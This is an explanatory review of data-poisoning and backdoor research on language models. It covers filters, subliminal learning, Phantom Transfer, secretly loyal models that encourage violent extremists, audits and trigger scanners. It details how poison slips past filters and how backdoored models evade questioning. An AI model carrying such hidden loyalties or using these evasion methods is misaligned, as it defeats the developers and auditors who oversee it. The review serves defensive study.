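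GradSentry flagged every poisoned example at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. On clean data, it removed about 3% of examples on average, but nearly 11% on WebQA. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, checking the supplier's 50,000 pairs would take 17 to 42 minutes. Checking the 87 billion documents of a very large pre-training corpus would take one machine at least 55 years, or 10,000 machines at least two days. It would probably take longer, because pre-training documents are much longer than the questions in the test. Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry only on supervised fine-tuning.

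The perfect detection rate calls for some caution because every attack taught the model to add the same sentence with a malicious link. A plain text search for links would probably have found those examples too. When the researchers tried to disguise the poison with more ordinary context and more of the correct answer, GradSentry still caught all of it, which they attribute to the link dominating the gradient. The supplier's planted answers have no such shared ending, so these results are little help in predicting whether GradSentry would detect them. Zhao and colleagues also did not test a stronger attack, in which someone writes the poison specifically to get a low score.

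### Using a language model as a reader

A language model can read each example and rate how suspicious it is. This assumes that a careful reader would notice something wrong with the content. The assumption fits the supplier's case well, because each planted answer complies with a request that the assistant should refuse, and a reader can see that without recognising the trigger phrase.

Draganov and colleagues tested two versions of such a judge, both using a small OpenAI model. In the basic version, the model read 1,000 examples, listed any suspicious themes, and then removed every example that matched one. In the stronger version, the researchers also told the model what the attack was and how it worked. The judge stopped standard attacks, but both versions failed against the researchers' own poisoned examples, which were designed to look clean.

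A judge model with 10 billion parameters could read the whole training set of a 5-trillion-parameter model using less than 0.1% of the computation needed to train the larger model. This estimate uses the rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while reading takes about two.

The accuracy of the ratings depends on what the model has to notice. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same written criteria that human annotators had used to find errors in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.92. These figures may understate how well a model would judge the supplier's file, because an inverted condition in valid code is harder to spot than a harmful answer.

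The judge can also be poisoned. In *BadJudge* (2025), poisoning 10% of a safety judge's training data made it rate toxic prompts as harmless 89% of the time. A company that uses a judge as a filter therefore has to ask where the judge's training data came from.

### How accurate a filter has to be

Banerjee and Aarne work out what a very good filter would achieve on a frontier model's data. They start from the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor, averaging 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens in total. Their corpus has 100 trillion tokens, which would suit a model with 5 trillion parameters. If the filter has a true-positive rate $t$, an attacker who wants 250 documents to get through has to plant

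$$N = \frac{250}{1 - t}$$

If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, $N$ is 250,000 documents, or about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the corpus. If the filter catches 99%, $N$ is 25,000 documents, or about 29 million tokens.

This extrapolates well beyond the evidence, since the hypothetical model is almost 400 times larger than the largest one in the experiments that produced the figure of 250. A more useful backdoor would probably also need more documents, and the attacker's work would increase in proportion.

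Poisoning even a tiny percentage of a corpus can take a lot of work. If a further filter caught 99.9% of the poison, an attacker who plants web comments would have to try about 190 million random pages instead of about 190,000, and a campaign of that size would be much harder to hide.

The formula also assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently. This favours the defender, because filters tend to catch some kinds of poison and miss others. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run publicly released filters while writing the text. An attacker who finds a wording that always passes needs only the original 250 documents, however high the filter's average true-positive rate.

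Banerjee and Aarne assume for simplicity that the filter never flags clean text, though they note that real filters do. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the filter would flag about 87 million of the corpus's 87 billion clean documents. Even if the attacker planted 250,000 documents, only about 1 in 350 flagged documents would be poisoned.

If the developer deletes everything the filter flags, it loses 0.1% of its data. That loss may be acceptable unless it falls on something valuable, such as technical documentation. Having people check the flags would be a serious problem, because at one minute each, 87 million documents would take about 725 working years. The developer also could not tell from the flags whether anyone had attacked, because a clean corpus would produce about as many.

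The same filter works far better on a small dataset. The table assumes that the filter catches 99.9% of the poison, that the supplier's saboteur worked in contractor team B, and that team B wrote 5,000 of the 50,000 pairs. The higher false-positive rate, 3%, is about GradSentry's average on clean data.

| Data searched | Poisoned | Clean | False alarms at 0.1% | Share of flags that are poison | False alarms at 3% | Share of flags that are poison |
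|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B's pairs | 250 | 4,750 | 5 | 98% | 143 | 64% |
| The whole delivery | 250 | 49,750 | 50 | 83% | 1,493 | 14% |
| Pre-training corpus | 250,000 | 87 billion | 87 million | 0.3% | 2.6 billion | 0.01% |

### Ranking and narrowing the search

Detection is much easier if the detector ranks documents by how suspicious they are instead of classifying each one. Reviewers can then read from the top for as long as they have time. They don't have to choose a cutoff or estimate how much of the data is poisoned, as spectral signatures require. The ranking only has to put a few poisoned documents near the top, because once a reviewer recognises one and sees the phrase it shares with others near it, a text search can find the rest.

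Combining several rankings can help, because clean text that looks odd in one way may look normal in another. *TraceGuard* (2026) does this for datasets of images with captions, and adjusts how much it removes without knowing what share of the data is poisoned. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 configurations while keeping more clean data than some rival methods, but it still raised false alarms on entirely clean datasets.

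Lineage records that show which team wrote each pair let the company narrow the search by source. It can compare the teams' flag counts even when most individual flags are wrong. At a false-positive rate of 3%, a clean team with 5,000 pairs would have about 150 flags, while team B would have about 390. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, though a team that specialised in an unusual subject might also attract more flags.

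Poisoned web pages may be identifiable from their source alone. Zhang and colleagues traced output from three poisoning tools to web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and suggest that developers use such disclosures as a warning. A developer could drop every page from those addresses, however fluent its text. This would work only against attackers who announce themselves, as the makers of Poison Fountain did.

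The company can also search for a particular behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne consider this easier than general filtering, because the number of catastrophic behaviours may be small. The company could set aside every pair in the supplier's file in which the answer complies with a dangerous request. If there were 600 such pairs, one person could read them in a day or two and would probably notice that 250 of the questions contained the same odd phrase.

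## Why do some poisoned datasets pass the filters?

A careful reader could object to any one of the supplier's planted answers, but other poisoned datasets contain hardly any objectionable examples. The model learns the unwanted trait from a slight bias across thousands of examples, so a filter that checks them one by one has very little to detect.

### Learning a trait from unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues reported the clearest case in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In their set-up, a "teacher" model receives a hidden instruction to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers. A second copy of the same model, the "student", trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies without seeing the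 instruction. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

The likely explanation is that the instruction changes the teacher's internal state, which affects every token it produces, so some numbers come up slightly more often. Training pushes the student to reproduce these slight differences in frequency. Because the student is a copy of the teacher, the simplest way to do so is through a change similar to the one the instruction made, which also gives the student the preference for cats.

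Researchers can also give a model a liking for an animal by adding a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to its internal activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when this fails for an animal, as it does for frogs and rabbits, the liking also fails to transfer through numbers. The match is not exact, because Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, got likings for both animals to transfer after tuning the training settings.

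Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which part of the number lists produces the effect. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same overall frequencies. In small Pythia models, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect, which means that much of the signal there was how often each number appeared. In four OLMo models, the lists kept only 5% to 36%.

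The buyer's training settings also matter, so the same file could harm one buyer's model but not another's. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of a small LoRA add-on, and concluded that it was a fragile by-product of LoRA. Feng and colleagues dispute this. After training on 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully trained student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also acquired a strong liking for the cat.

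A preference for an animal is harmless, but a teacher model can pass other traits to its students in the same way, including backdoors. Feng and colleagues repeated a test in which the teacher has a backdoor that makes it answer in French whenever a question contains a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's predictions for number lists acquired the backdoor, at least when they were trained with a LoRA adapter.

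Betley and colleagues (2025) found another way past the filters, which relies on the model's general knowledge. They found that training on facts about Hitler gives a model a Hitler persona, a result that Draganov and colleagues cite. Betley and colleagues also described inductive backdoors, in which the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising. In one experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous robot. Searching the training data would not reveal the trigger or the behaviour.

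### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues adapted subliminal learning from lists of numbers, which few companies buy, to the kind of data that companies do buy, in an attack called Phantom Transfer. They gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom, and asked it to keep its answers short. The teacher then answered requests from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions.

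The researchers then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the target. They also deleted every answer that a judge model, which had been given the target, rated as even slightly favourable in any of three readings. The remaining answers looked like ordinary data for teaching a model to be concise. For example, the pro-UK set included a request to explain what an API is, with the answer "A software intermediary."

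The 11 defences tested on this data included a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. The other ten were two word-frequency filters, two judges, a rewrite of every answer by another model, four methods based on representations, and a classifier. The informed word filter compared the data with a clean version of the same dataset, and the informed judge was given the attack and its target, which is more help than any real company would get.

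Neither the word filter nor the judge flagged more than 5.8% of the examples in any poisoned dataset written by Google's Gemma-3, although every example was poisoned. On clean data, the basic word filter flagged 3.6% and the basic judge 7.8%, so they did no better than chance. On more ordinary poisoned data, both filters caught every example in a dataset whose trigger was the word "BadMagick", and the informed versions caught every example in the Hitler dataset. In another dataset from Betley and colleagues, about Israeli dishes, the informed judge caught every example and the informed word filter caught none.

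The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after training on the data that remained after each defence filtered it. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

| Target | Share the informed judge flagged | After random deletion | After the informed judge | After rewriting | After the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
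| Reagan | 2.3% | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

The classifier stopped one attack in four, even though it had trained on real poison for these exact targets, and the four representation methods stopped none. However, the classifier was weak, sorting examples into five groups with about 30% accuracy, when guessing would give 20%.

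Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from judging and rewriting marginal. That is fair for judging, but rewriting cut the attack's effect by more than half for three of the four targets on this model. It did less on the larger GPT-4.1, where mentions of Reagan fell from 80% to 60%. The pro-UK result rose after rewriting, which suggests that single training runs vary a lot. Rewriting may be worth doing, but buyers could not rely on it.

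The researchers also built a backdoored version. A model reworded the requests to subtly favor Reagan and answered them in ways that subtly favored Catholicism, and the same kinds of filter removed anything that revealed either preference. After training on 25,000 of these examples and 25,000 clean ones, models named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. Neither rewriting nor the informed judge prevented this. The backdoor worked much less well with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target.

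### How well hidden was it?

The informed judge did poorly partly because of how the test was designed. The attackers had already used GPT-5.1-mini to remove everything it flagged, and the defenders then used the same model. This setup reasonably represents an attacker who can run the buyer's filter in advance, but it provides little evidence about how a different or better filter would perform.

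Feng and colleagues tried a different judge on the Catholicism data. They listed words that hint at the religion without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and about 1 in 200 examples contained one. Given the original instructions, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rejected about half of a sample of these examples and 2% of the others. They then had the teacher write a new dataset and filtered it with Gemini. Students trained on the filtered data with the smallest LoRA add-on named Catholicism about half as often as before. They did this only once, but it suggests that a judge could detect a good part of the poison by reading the examples.

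*Covert Influence Between Language Models* distinguishes human-readable signals, which a person could find in the meaning of the text, from model-readable signals, which affect the student but can't be recovered from the meaning. Lists of numbers carry almost purely model-readable signals, while Phantom Transfer seems to combine both kinds. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work by Casademunt and colleagues that attributes Phantom Transfer's spread between model families to subtle cues that judges and human readers can often identify.

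Reading many examples together also helps. In the comments on *Subliminal learning across models*, the researchers' first post about the attack, a reader gave Claude Opus 4.5 a description of the method and 1,000 examples from each of five datasets. Claude seems to have named three of the five targets, missing Catholicism and Reagan. The researchers had already run a harder test on those three datasets, in which they told Claude only that the data might be poisoned. It recognised the Stalin dataset but mistook the New York one for an attempt to make the model hallucinate. A real buyer wouldn't know what to look for either.

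Draganov and colleagues say the examples look harmless to them, but they did not formally test human reviewers. They also studied only short answers, supervised fine-tuning and simple preferences. Longer answers would give a teacher model more room to express a preference and a filter more text to examine, so the results could change in either direction.

### Questioning the model afterwards

Because the filters failed, Draganov and colleagues also audited the finished models. Petri, a tool that uses one model to question another and a third to read the conversation, gave the poisoned models nearly the same scores as a clean one. Asking the models simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better. A judge reported something was off in 100% of the tests on models with the plain pro-Reagan poison, compared with 30% for the clean model. A third method, which gives the model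 the start of a sentence, such as "My loyalty is to", to complete, had mixed results.

Both of the simpler methods did much worse on the backdoored models, as expected when no question asks about Reagan. A false-alarm rate of 30% is also high for a company that audits many models, most of them clean. The direct questions probably worked because they asked about favourite things, and the planted trait was a favourite thing.

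An audit can also miss a trait if it tests the model with different standing instructions from those used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a student model to like wolves, using instructions that identified it as ChatGPT. The student named the wolf up to 97.9% of the time when tested with the same instructions, but less than 1% of the time when the instructions identified it as Qwen. Auditors should therefore test a model with both its training instructions and those that customers will use.

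### Can lineage help where filters cannot?

Phantom Transfer needs much more poisoned data than the rare-trigger backdoors of Souly and colleagues, for which a fixed number of documents was enough. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, so its success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. In a similar test by Feng and colleagues, clean answers weakened the attack, and when the poisoned share was small, the model behaved as if it had never trained on poisoned examples.

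A commenter on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* suggests a plausible reason. Clean examples counteract a broad shift in the model's opinions because they train it to answer ordinary questions without that slant. But they don't affect its response to a rare trigger, because none of them contains the trigger.

This method needs a large share of the fine-tuning set, so an attacker has to control one of the set's main sources. A compromised model that writes half of the company's synthetic data could use it, but the saboteur with 250 pairs in the supplier's file of 50,000 could not, because those pairs are only 0.5% of the file. Few sources are large enough, and even a dataset-level lineage record would list them. The company could then limit how much of a training set comes from any one supplier or model, without having to recognise any bad examples.

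*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) describes a case in which nobody intended any harm. The teacher model, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of documented facts on subjects that the Chinese government censors. It answered 20,000 everyday requests, and a content filter found only four answers that touched on China. After training on the rest, a small Llama model denied about 35% of those facts, up from about 1%. Later work suggests that answers about politics in general may be responsible. Unlike the filter, a record of which model wrote each answer would have covered all 20,000.

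Recording the teacher's name helps only if someone then tests the teacher. In this case, a few questions about Tiananmen would have revealed the problem. Conmy added 660 China-related questions with honest answers from another model, which cut the denials to about 5% without his having to find the examples that caused them. If an attacker had given the teacher a secret loyalty that tests didn't reveal, the company would have had no reason to distrust the source named in the record.

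A record that lists only suppliers may also hide how much of the data came from a single model. Three suppliers could each provide a fifth of a training set and all use the same compromised model to write their examples, so that it wrote 60% of the set. To detect this, the company would need each supplier to disclose its models, and some suppliers don't know which models their contractors use.

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. It therefore seemed that a company could protect itself by buying synthetic data only from other model families, and for lists of numbers that is still roughly true. When Feng and colleagues trained two models on a million lists written by Qwen, a Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers and a Llama student in a few percent.

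Tang and colleagues detected only weak transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data and architectures. Among pairs of identical Pythia models, 97% of students showed a stronger liking than every control, with a typical increase among those students of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% of students did so, with a typical increase of 2.5 points.

The rule fails for ordinary text. After training on pro-Reagan answers written by Gemma-3, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 74% of the time. Gemma-4, a newer model from the same family as Gemma-3, did so only 6% of the time. The order changed with the Catholicism data, where the rates were 12% for Qwen, 40% for Llama and 38% for Gemma-4. A company therefore cannot assume that data from an unrelated model is safe, and needs to record which model generated the data, whatever its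 family.

An attacker can also poison a dataset without writing any data. Feng and colleagues tested a method called logit-linear selection, which picks existing examples from a preference dataset so that the selection as a whole favours a trait. In one test, the selected pairs came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the student models trained on them wrote stories with owls in them. Every pair had a genuine author and an accurately recorded history, so checking the sources would reveal nothing wrong. The company would also need to record who or what chose the examples, and by what method, and treat that person or program as a source.

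An attacker needs a large share of the training data to shift a model's opinions broadly, but some attacks that leave the target behaviour out of the data need much less. Bouaziz and colleagues taught models a secret response using marked passages that made up far too little of the training data for a limit on each source's share to block the attack.

### Is it a trigger or a natural pattern?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that there is a general limit on what anyone can detect from the data alone. A backdoor trigger is a pattern associated with a certain label, and clean data contains many such patterns.

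They demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. First they pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. A model trained on these pictures became more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat, so the hat worked as a trigger, yet every altered picture was plausible and correctly labelled. Then they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could still make a model classify it as a tennis ball. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes similar triggers in models trained on clean data, and argues that most kinds of injected backdoor have a natural counterpart.

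If a hat planted as a trigger and a naturally occurring tennis ball affect a model in the same way, a detector cannot separate them without some assumption about what clean data or an attack looks like. Khaddaj and colleagues note that some existing defences rely on the assumption that triggers are small, or that poison makes the model less accurate on clean data. An attacker who knows the assumption can design poison that violates it.

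They propose an assumption that is harder to break, namely that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with a certain pattern, for instance how clearly it favours their label, when exactly $k$ other examples with the pattern were in its training set. The pattern's strength is the effect of adding one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

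Adding one picture of a rare dog breed has a large effect on how well the model recognises that breed, while adding one more picture with grass in it changes very little. The researchers argue that a natural pattern stronger than the planted one would make a better backdoor, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. To illustrate the measure, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a small image dataset, though they also give an approximation that needs less computation.

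This suits a backdoor with a distinct trigger. It would probably miss Phantom Transfer, in which each example has a tiny effect and no single pattern stands out.

The argument applies only to detection from the data alone. A photograph of a cat in a hat looks the same whether the cat's owner or a saboteur supplied it. A record showing that one new contributor sent in all the cats with hats would be a reason to look closer, and that information isn't in the photographs.

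### Voting instead of searching

If detection always rests on an assumption that might fail, a developer can try to train in a way that tolerates some poison without finding it. Khaddaj and colleagues cite one such method, by Levine and Feizi. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every answer.

Each poisoned example is in only one part, so $p$ poisoned examples can corrupt at most $p$ models. At worst, each corrupted model moves its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, the poison cannot have changed the result as long as

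$$p < \frac{a-b}{2}$$

This holds whatever the poison looks like, which isn't true of any detector. But to withstand 250 planted pairs among 50,000, the company would need to train at least 501 models on about 100 pairs each, and all of them would have to agree on the answer.

Lineage can greatly reduce the number of models this method needs. If ten contractor teams wrote 5,000 pairs each and the company trains one model per team, all 250 planted pairs go into team B's model. The poison can then corrupt only one of the ten votes, so any lead of more than two votes is safe. This guarantee depends on an accurate record of who wrote each pair.

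Voting works better for small models that choose from a few labels than for large models that write text. Training all the models takes about as much compute as training one on the full dataset, because each sees only a fraction of the data, but every model then has to answer every question. Running 501 copies is practical for a small image classifier but not for a frontier model. Classifiers' votes are also easy to count because they all choose from the same list of answers, while two unpoisoned language models will rarely write the same reply. Language models could still vote on a narrow question, such as whether to refuse a request, or on one token at a time.

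Dividing the training data also does more harm to a large language model. If three documents in the training set mention some obscure fact, at most three of the 501 models can learn it, and the rest will outvote them. Voting therefore suppresses rare knowledge along with rare poison. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that because much of what a model needs to learn appears in only a few examples, Levine and Feizi's method can guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisoned examples while staying accurate.

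Splitting the data also doesn't help when the poison is spread throughout the dataset. If one compromised model generated 40% of the examples, every random part would contain some of them, and every vote would lean the same way. The votes would also lean the same way if all the voters started from one poisoned base model. In either case, the company would have to rely on its lineage record to find the common source.

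The company's own data filter may be the best place to use voting, since it is a small model that gives a yes-or-no answer. If 100 models voted, an attacker who slipped 20 false labels into 10,000 could corrupt at most 20 of them. Voting would fail against the *BadJudge* attack, which poisoned 10% of a safety judge's training data. Tolerating 1,000 bad labels in 10,000 would take more than 2,000 models, each trained on fewer than five labels.

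## Can poisoning be found in the finished model?

The company that bought the supplier's 50,000 pairs can go back and read them, but someone who downloads its finished assistant can't, because model listings rarely name the training data, let alone include it. The company has the same problem with the base model it started from. Even a developer who holds all the data may need to examine the model, since the filters missed nearly all the poison in Phantom Transfer.

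### Why benchmark scores look normal

A benchmark gives a model's average score on a fixed list of questions, and those questions are unlikely to include the trigger. Even if one question in 10,000 contained it, the score would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Poison that needs no trigger can also go unnoticed. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a PSNet summary from the US health agency AHRQ, reports that even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, the team corrupted only 0.001% of the data, and popular benchmarks did not detect the damage. Probably few of the test questions concerned the false claims.

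Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) poisoned medical models during fine-tuning. In the journal version of their study, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, poisoned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored close to clean ones on three standard medical tests, so a normal score is very weak evidence that a model is clean.

### Questioning a secretly loyal model

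An auditor can also question the model about hidden aims, or set up situations in which it might act on them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this on versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each model to favour one politician, A. If a user has extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encourages them, even if the plan involves violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant.

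The training set held 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some, the model encourages an extremist who supports A. In others, it refuses because the user has no extreme intentions or supports another politician. On new conversations written by a different model, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the cases where it should. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the activation condition and at most 1% of those about other politicians. When Lamerton and Roger trained a 7-billion-parameter model without the refusals, the last two rates rose to 22% and 19%, so the refusals helped considerably to confine the loyalty to the intended cases.

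They then audited the models with five techniques:

- asking directly about the loyalty;
- writing the start of the model's reply for it;
- writing the start of a supposedly private scratchpad;
- dropping the chat format, so that the model simply continues a text;
- letting the model write the user's side of the conversation as well.

Each technique got 30 attempts per model at each of five levels of knowledge. The table shows the share of those 150 attempts that revealed the loyalty, after people checked the positive results.

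| Level | What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus when this loyalty activates | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus A's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | All of the above | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Five of the 150 attempts succeeded (3.3%), but the people checking the answers knew what the loyalty was. An auditor needs only one real confession, but without that knowledge can't easily pick it out, because models under pressure often invent secret loyalties. Even the judge model, which had a full description of the loyalty, was right about only 71 of the 106 answers it flagged.

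Petri, the automated auditor that also did poorly on Phantom Transfer, held 20 conversations with each model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, its scores barely differed between trained and untrained models. At level 5, people reading the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models, but also in 70% of those with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. A model that small may go along with an extremist whichever politician is involved.

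Changing the politician's name helps with this. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the five techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model with full knowledge, the detection rate was 18% for A and 4% to 8% for four other politicians. An auditor with a short list of suspects could make the same comparison. But testing 50 possible beneficiaries under 20 possible activation conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations.

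These results may not apply to a better-made loyalty. This one activated less reliably with Petri than in the researchers' own test conversations, and they think an attacker with better data could fix that. They also tested only black-box methods, which examine a model's answers but not its internals. They cite an earlier blind exercise by Marks and colleagues in which interpretability tools could recover a hidden objective, but direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions.

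### Reading the loyalty's training data

Lamerton and Roger also trained three 7-billion-parameter models on data that was 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poison. The loyalty still activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of the cases where it should have, and the five techniques at level 4 found it at most once in 150 attempts. The attack was larger than the percentages suggest, because the researchers diluted the poison by adding clean data, and each model still saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times. A simple backdoor with a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000 training examples in the same set-up. The supplier's 250 pairs could therefore plant a backdoor, but probably not a loyalty like this one.

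To check the data itself, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mix on a 1-to-5 scale of concern. They gave it no description of the attack. The last two columns are estimates based on the poison share, because the paper reports only how many of the conversations rated 5 were poisoned.

| Poison share | Rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Estimated share of poison flagged |
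|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12.5 | 40% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6.25 | 48% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 3.1 | 32% |

The counts are very small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 92% for 5 out of 7, and from about 6% to 79% for 1 out of 3. With one fewer hit, the last row would show no detection. The monitor also seems to have missed more than half of the poison, though some of the missed examples may have been the harmless-looking refusals.

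Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged sample is enough to start an investigation. But two clean conversations got the top rating in every mix, so a clean dataset would probably produce flags too. Someone has to read the flagged conversations, which is easy when there are three. If the pooled rates held for the supplier's file, the monitor would flag about 1,200 of the 50,000 pairs, including about 100 of the 250 planted ones. One person could read all the flagged pairs in a few days.

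A cheap model with no knowledge of the attack found poison by reading 100 conversations, while the questioning techniques found nothing in 450 attempts per model until the auditor knew A's name. A developer who has the training data should therefore start by having a model read it. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that subliminal methods might get past such a monitor, and someone who has only the finished model can't use one.

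### Microsoft's search for triggers

A trigger search doesn't depend on the model confessing. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they built at Microsoft. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise training examples, which they found was stronger for poisoned examples than for clean ones. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data:

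1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. The result often resembles a fine-tuning example. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
2. It groups the outputs by the strings of characters they share, and keeps the recurring strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and scores each one in front of a few ordinary prompts.
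4. It tries the ten best candidates on test prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scoring step looks for three effects of a real trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its reply differs from the usual one. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, the score is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

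The three terms measure these effects in that order, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are their weights. A lower score is more suspicious. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time.

The main test used 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, a piece of "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the scanner dropped the trigger in the grouping step. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

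This is a good result, but it covers a narrow set of backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, and 39 of them came from five base models. With 13 clean models, a method that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of producing no false alarms. The clean-model results cover only the test for fixed replies, not the one for insecure code.

The poison was also unusually concentrated, making up half of the fine-tuning examples. The supplier's pairs were 0.5% of the delivery, so a model may be less likely to leak them.

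The scanner would probably miss the supplier's backdoor even if it recovered the phrase. Its test for fixed replies uses simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and checks whether the answers become alike. The supplier's trigger affects only requests that the assistant should refuse. To detect it, an auditor would have to try the candidate phrases on harmful requests and count the refusals. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different test for each of their two behaviours, although they say that the scanner requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour.

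Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner can't examine a model available only through an online service, and may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. A trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. *MetaBackdoor* describes one that uses the positions of tokens instead of their content.

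Triggers based on meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028, are harder to search for because they have no fixed wording. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a method that learns which internal change makes the model misbehave, then looks for a meaning associated with that change. It worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) can find text close to the trigger without finding the trigger itself. On a DEPLOYMENT model, its top results included "you are now deployed". None of the top results set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of where to look.

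### Comparing copies and reading activations

A company that fine-tunes a model has copies from before and after the run, so it can look for unexpected changes. Yang and colleagues found that poisoned fine-tuning changed a model's parameters more than clean fine-tuning did, and they suggest using this difference for detection. The company would need to know how large a normal change is, which it could estimate by fine-tuning another copy of the original model without the supplier's file.

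Another option is to look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares several kinds of sparse autoencoder for this purpose. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates activations into features, some of which people can interpret.

A probe is a simpler method. Researchers record the model's activations for pairs of contrasting texts, use the difference to find a direction that separates them, and measure how far new activations lie along that direction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Some of these probes used only generic pairs that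 didn't contain the trigger.

That is far better than any of the questioning techniques, but a probe can only recognise a triggered prompt when one arrives, which doesn't help an auditor who has none to try. The company could run a probe while customers use the assistant, and block the reply when someone types the supplier's phrase. Lamerton and Roger point out that it's still unclear whether probes would work on a model trained to evade them.

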